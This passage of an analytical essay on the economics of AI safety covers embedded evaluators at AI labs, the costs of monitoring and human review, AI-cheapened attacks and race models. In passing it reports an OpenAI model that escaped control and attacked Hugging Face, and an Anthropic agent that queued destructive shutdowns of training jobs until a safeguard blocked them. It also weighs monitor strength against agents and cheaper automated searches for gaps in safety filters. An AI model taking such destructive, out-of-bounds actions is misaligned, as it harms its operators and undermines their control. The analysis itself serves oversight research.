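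Better AI can also make it harder to find a control group. METR had been running randomised trials of how much AI speeds up software developers, in which the developers had to do some of their work without AI. Some developers now decline to take part, or leave out tasks on which they expect AI to save them time, so METR considers the method unreliable.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators used to test a model mainly in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this misses dangers that arise earlier. Its example is an OpenAI model that got out of control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The risk also depends on the developer's own monitoring and procedures, which an evaluator can't examine by questioning the finished model.

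Evaluators therefore need to spend more time inside the companies. According to METR, one of its employees spent three weeks in March 2026 testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. By October, six METR staff were working at Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of its people would work at OpenAI for four months, about 35 times the labour of METR's three-week exercise, though with a wider scope.

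OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Goodfire and Transluce as three more organisations in the same programme. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay to review the company's alignment tests. The host must also provide a secure workplace, answer questions and settle disputes over what the evaluators may publish.

Anthropic doesn't pay METR, according to the Chinese outlet IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). METR gets its funding from individuals, charities and government bodies, and takes no donations from AI companies or their staff. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

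Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest a much larger sum, at least $1 billion over five years, in building capacity for this work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Together that is at least $400 million a year, enough for 1,000 people at an assumed $400,000 each. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. An evaluator that depends on the developer's money has a reason to be lenient, and one that depends on charity may not be able to grow as fast as the industry.

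Even with good access, evaluators may not be able to publish what they learn. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative in its November assessment, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say it had relied on redacted material. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Sam Altman promised.

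Evaluators with this much access also become targets for thieves, and protecting them adds to the cost of having them. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

### Ten times the use

A check that adds 1% to the cost of each action still adds 1% when a company runs ten times as many actions. The total cost of checks rises tenfold, but so does the cost of everything else, and customers usually pay for both. Human review is harder to expand than these checks.

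Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, at a cent each. An automatic check adds 1% to that cost and sends one action in 1,000 to a person, who spends two minutes reviewing it and costs $60 an hour. The table shows how these costs change when use grows tenfold.

| Per day (invented example) | Before | Ten times the use, same share reviewed | Ten times the use, same staff |
|---|---|---|---|
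| Cost of running the agents | $10,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Automatic checks | $100 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Actions that people review | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of all actions | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Human review | $2,000 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

If people keep reviewing the same share, the company needs 333 hours of review a day instead of 33. Suppose computing also becomes ten times cheaper. Running the agents then costs $10,000 again and the checks cost $100, but human review still costs $20,000. Review used to cost a fifth as much as running the agents, and now it costs twice as much.

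To keep the same staff, the company needs a more accurate check. Suppose 10 actions in a million are dangerous, and the check flags nine of them along with 991 harmless ones. At ten million actions, a check that caught the same share of dangerous actions would flag 90 of them, so it could flag only 910 harmless ones to keep the total at 1,000. Its false alarm rate would have to fall by about 91%.

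Misses also grow with use. The check used to miss one dangerous action a day and now misses ten. To get back to one a day, the company would have to cut the miss rate from 10% to 1%.

The cost of the automatic check may not stay at 1% either. In METR's monitoring experiments, detection depended on how capable the monitor was relative to the agent. A small model may be good enough to monitor this year's agents but not next year's, and the price of running the best available model has been rising.

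### Attackers' costs fall too

On 21 October 2026, PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, received emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before they were repaired. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

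One team may find a flaw and write a fix in a few days, but the fix protects a website only once its owner installs it. Suppose owners update half the remaining vulnerable sites each day. After a week, fewer than 1% are still vulnerable, so an attacker who needs a week to build a working attack has few targets left. If AI cuts that time to a day, half the sites are still vulnerable when the attack is ready. To leave as few targets as before, site owners would have to do a week's worth of updates in a day, which requires automatic updates or a lot of staff on call.

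Early damage to PHP was fairly limited. By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported no mass exploitation. The researchers' AI audits probably helped by giving defenders a chance to repair the flaws before criminals found them.

For a program that seldom changes, cheap audits should eventually favour the defender, because each repaired flaw is gone for good. The danger is greatest in the years before most of the old flaws have been found. It may persist where companies add code faster than anyone can audit it.

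Falling AI prices can also make attacks on AI safety controls cheaper. A tester needed 30 hours to find a serious gap in Anthropic's latest answer filters, which would cost about $3,000 at $100 an hour. Suppose an AI system could do that search for $300. If its price fell 13-fold a year, the rate Roodman measured on benchmarks, then a year later the search would cost about $23. A filter that held up well against human experts might then need new tests against automated attackers, and probably more frequent updates.

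### Do cheaper controls invite more risk?

People may use a safer tool in riskier ways. Anthropic says auto mode makes it more practical to leave a model running unattended for hours, and Nuro now has research agents that run overnight.

Economists call this response the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman, who argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that American drivers had responded to mandatory safety equipment by driving less carefully. He concluded that the rules had not reduced road deaths overall, because additional pedestrian deaths offset any lives saved inside cars. But *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, by Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003), found that seat belts reduced deaths overall and found no significant evidence that drivers became less careful.

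For AI agents, the effect depends on how much more people use them. If a control prevents a share s of incidents and nothing else changes, total harm rises only if use grows by more than a factor of

1 / (1 − s)

If a control stops 80% of incidents, use would have to grow more than fivefold before total incidents rose. In the flagged sessions Anthropic studied, serious unrequested harm was 62% less common with auto mode, so use would have to reach about 2.6 times its original level to cancel out that reduction. Pull requests among business customers rose by only 25%, though neither the 62% nor the 25% figure comes from a randomised comparison.

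The formula also holds the damage per incident constant, which may be wrong if users respond to a safer agent by giving it wider access. In one case at Anthropic, an agent tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of containers and had queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode blocked the commands, but a miss would have done far more damage than breaking a few files on one laptop. If damage per incident grew tenfold, a control that stopped 80% of incidents would leave total harm twice as high as before, even with no increase in use.

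### Safety and speed in a race

Competition between developers could produce a similar effect. Robert Trager, a political scientist, and several co-authors have built formal models of technology races in which safety competes with performance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes one of these models, by Stafford and colleagues (2022), as combining a nuclear arms race with a patent race. Each side fears both a catastrophe and its rival's victory, and gains from finishing first.

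A much simpler race shows why cheaper safety might not reduce the risk. Two equally matched developers choose how much performance to build into their systems, x and y. The first developer wins with probability x / (x + y). If it wins, its system causes a disaster with probability c × x, where c is the danger per unit of performance and falls as safety gets cheaper. A win without a disaster is worth V, and a disaster costs each developer H, whichever of them caused it. If each makes its best choice given the other's, both choose

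x = V / (c × (3V + 2H))

and the probability of disaster is

c × x = V / (3V + 2H)

The probability does not depend on the danger c. With V at $100 billion and H at $350 billion, it is 10%. If new safety research halves c, both developers double their performance and the probability is still 10%. Neither developer gains an advantage over the other, although customers may get better products.

This cancellation is complete only if lower safety is the sole downside of higher performance. If developers also have to pay for chips and researchers, they won't double performance. Suppose those costs lower the risk to 5% before c is halved. Halving c then reduces the risk to 3.3%. If a law or a chip shortage held performance fixed, the risk would fall by the full half, to 2.5%.

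Cheaper safety can also increase risk if it leads a developer to release a product it would otherwise have withheld. Suppose a release would earn $20 billion and carry a 10% risk of a disaster that costs the developer $350 billion. The expected loss is $35 billion, so the developer doesn't release. If a better filter halves the risk, the expected loss falls to $17.5 billion and the developer goes ahead, which raises the risk from this release from zero to 5%. Society might still gain if the product is useful enough, but the developer doesn't include harm to everyone else in its calculation.

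Overconfidence can have the same result, so a control that is weaker than developers believe can be worse than none. If the two racing developers believe c has halved when it has fallen by only a quarter, they still double performance, and the probability of disaster rises from 10% to 15%.

Some evidence suggests that racing affects decisions about safety. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants' choices depended on their opponent's last move and on who was ahead, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. This supports the idea that competition matters as well as people's appetite for risk, but the experiment was a simplified game and doesn't show how a real company would respond if safety measures cost less.

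Anthropic's behaviour fits both sides of the argument. Its answer filters helped it release models it might otherwise have held back, as in the example of the $20 billion release. But its release pause in November 2026 shows that it didn't consider a filter enough reason to release a model.

Reducing the resources that safety controls need is more likely to reduce risk if it mainly saves time. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that developing advanced AI without regard for safety is faster and easier, so a race would draw time and money away from safety research. If a careful developer could work as fast as a careless one, a company that had fallen behind would gain no speed by dropping its controls. A check that runs in the background during development could avoid delays, whereas an eight-week trial before each release would leave the careful company eight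 weeks behind.
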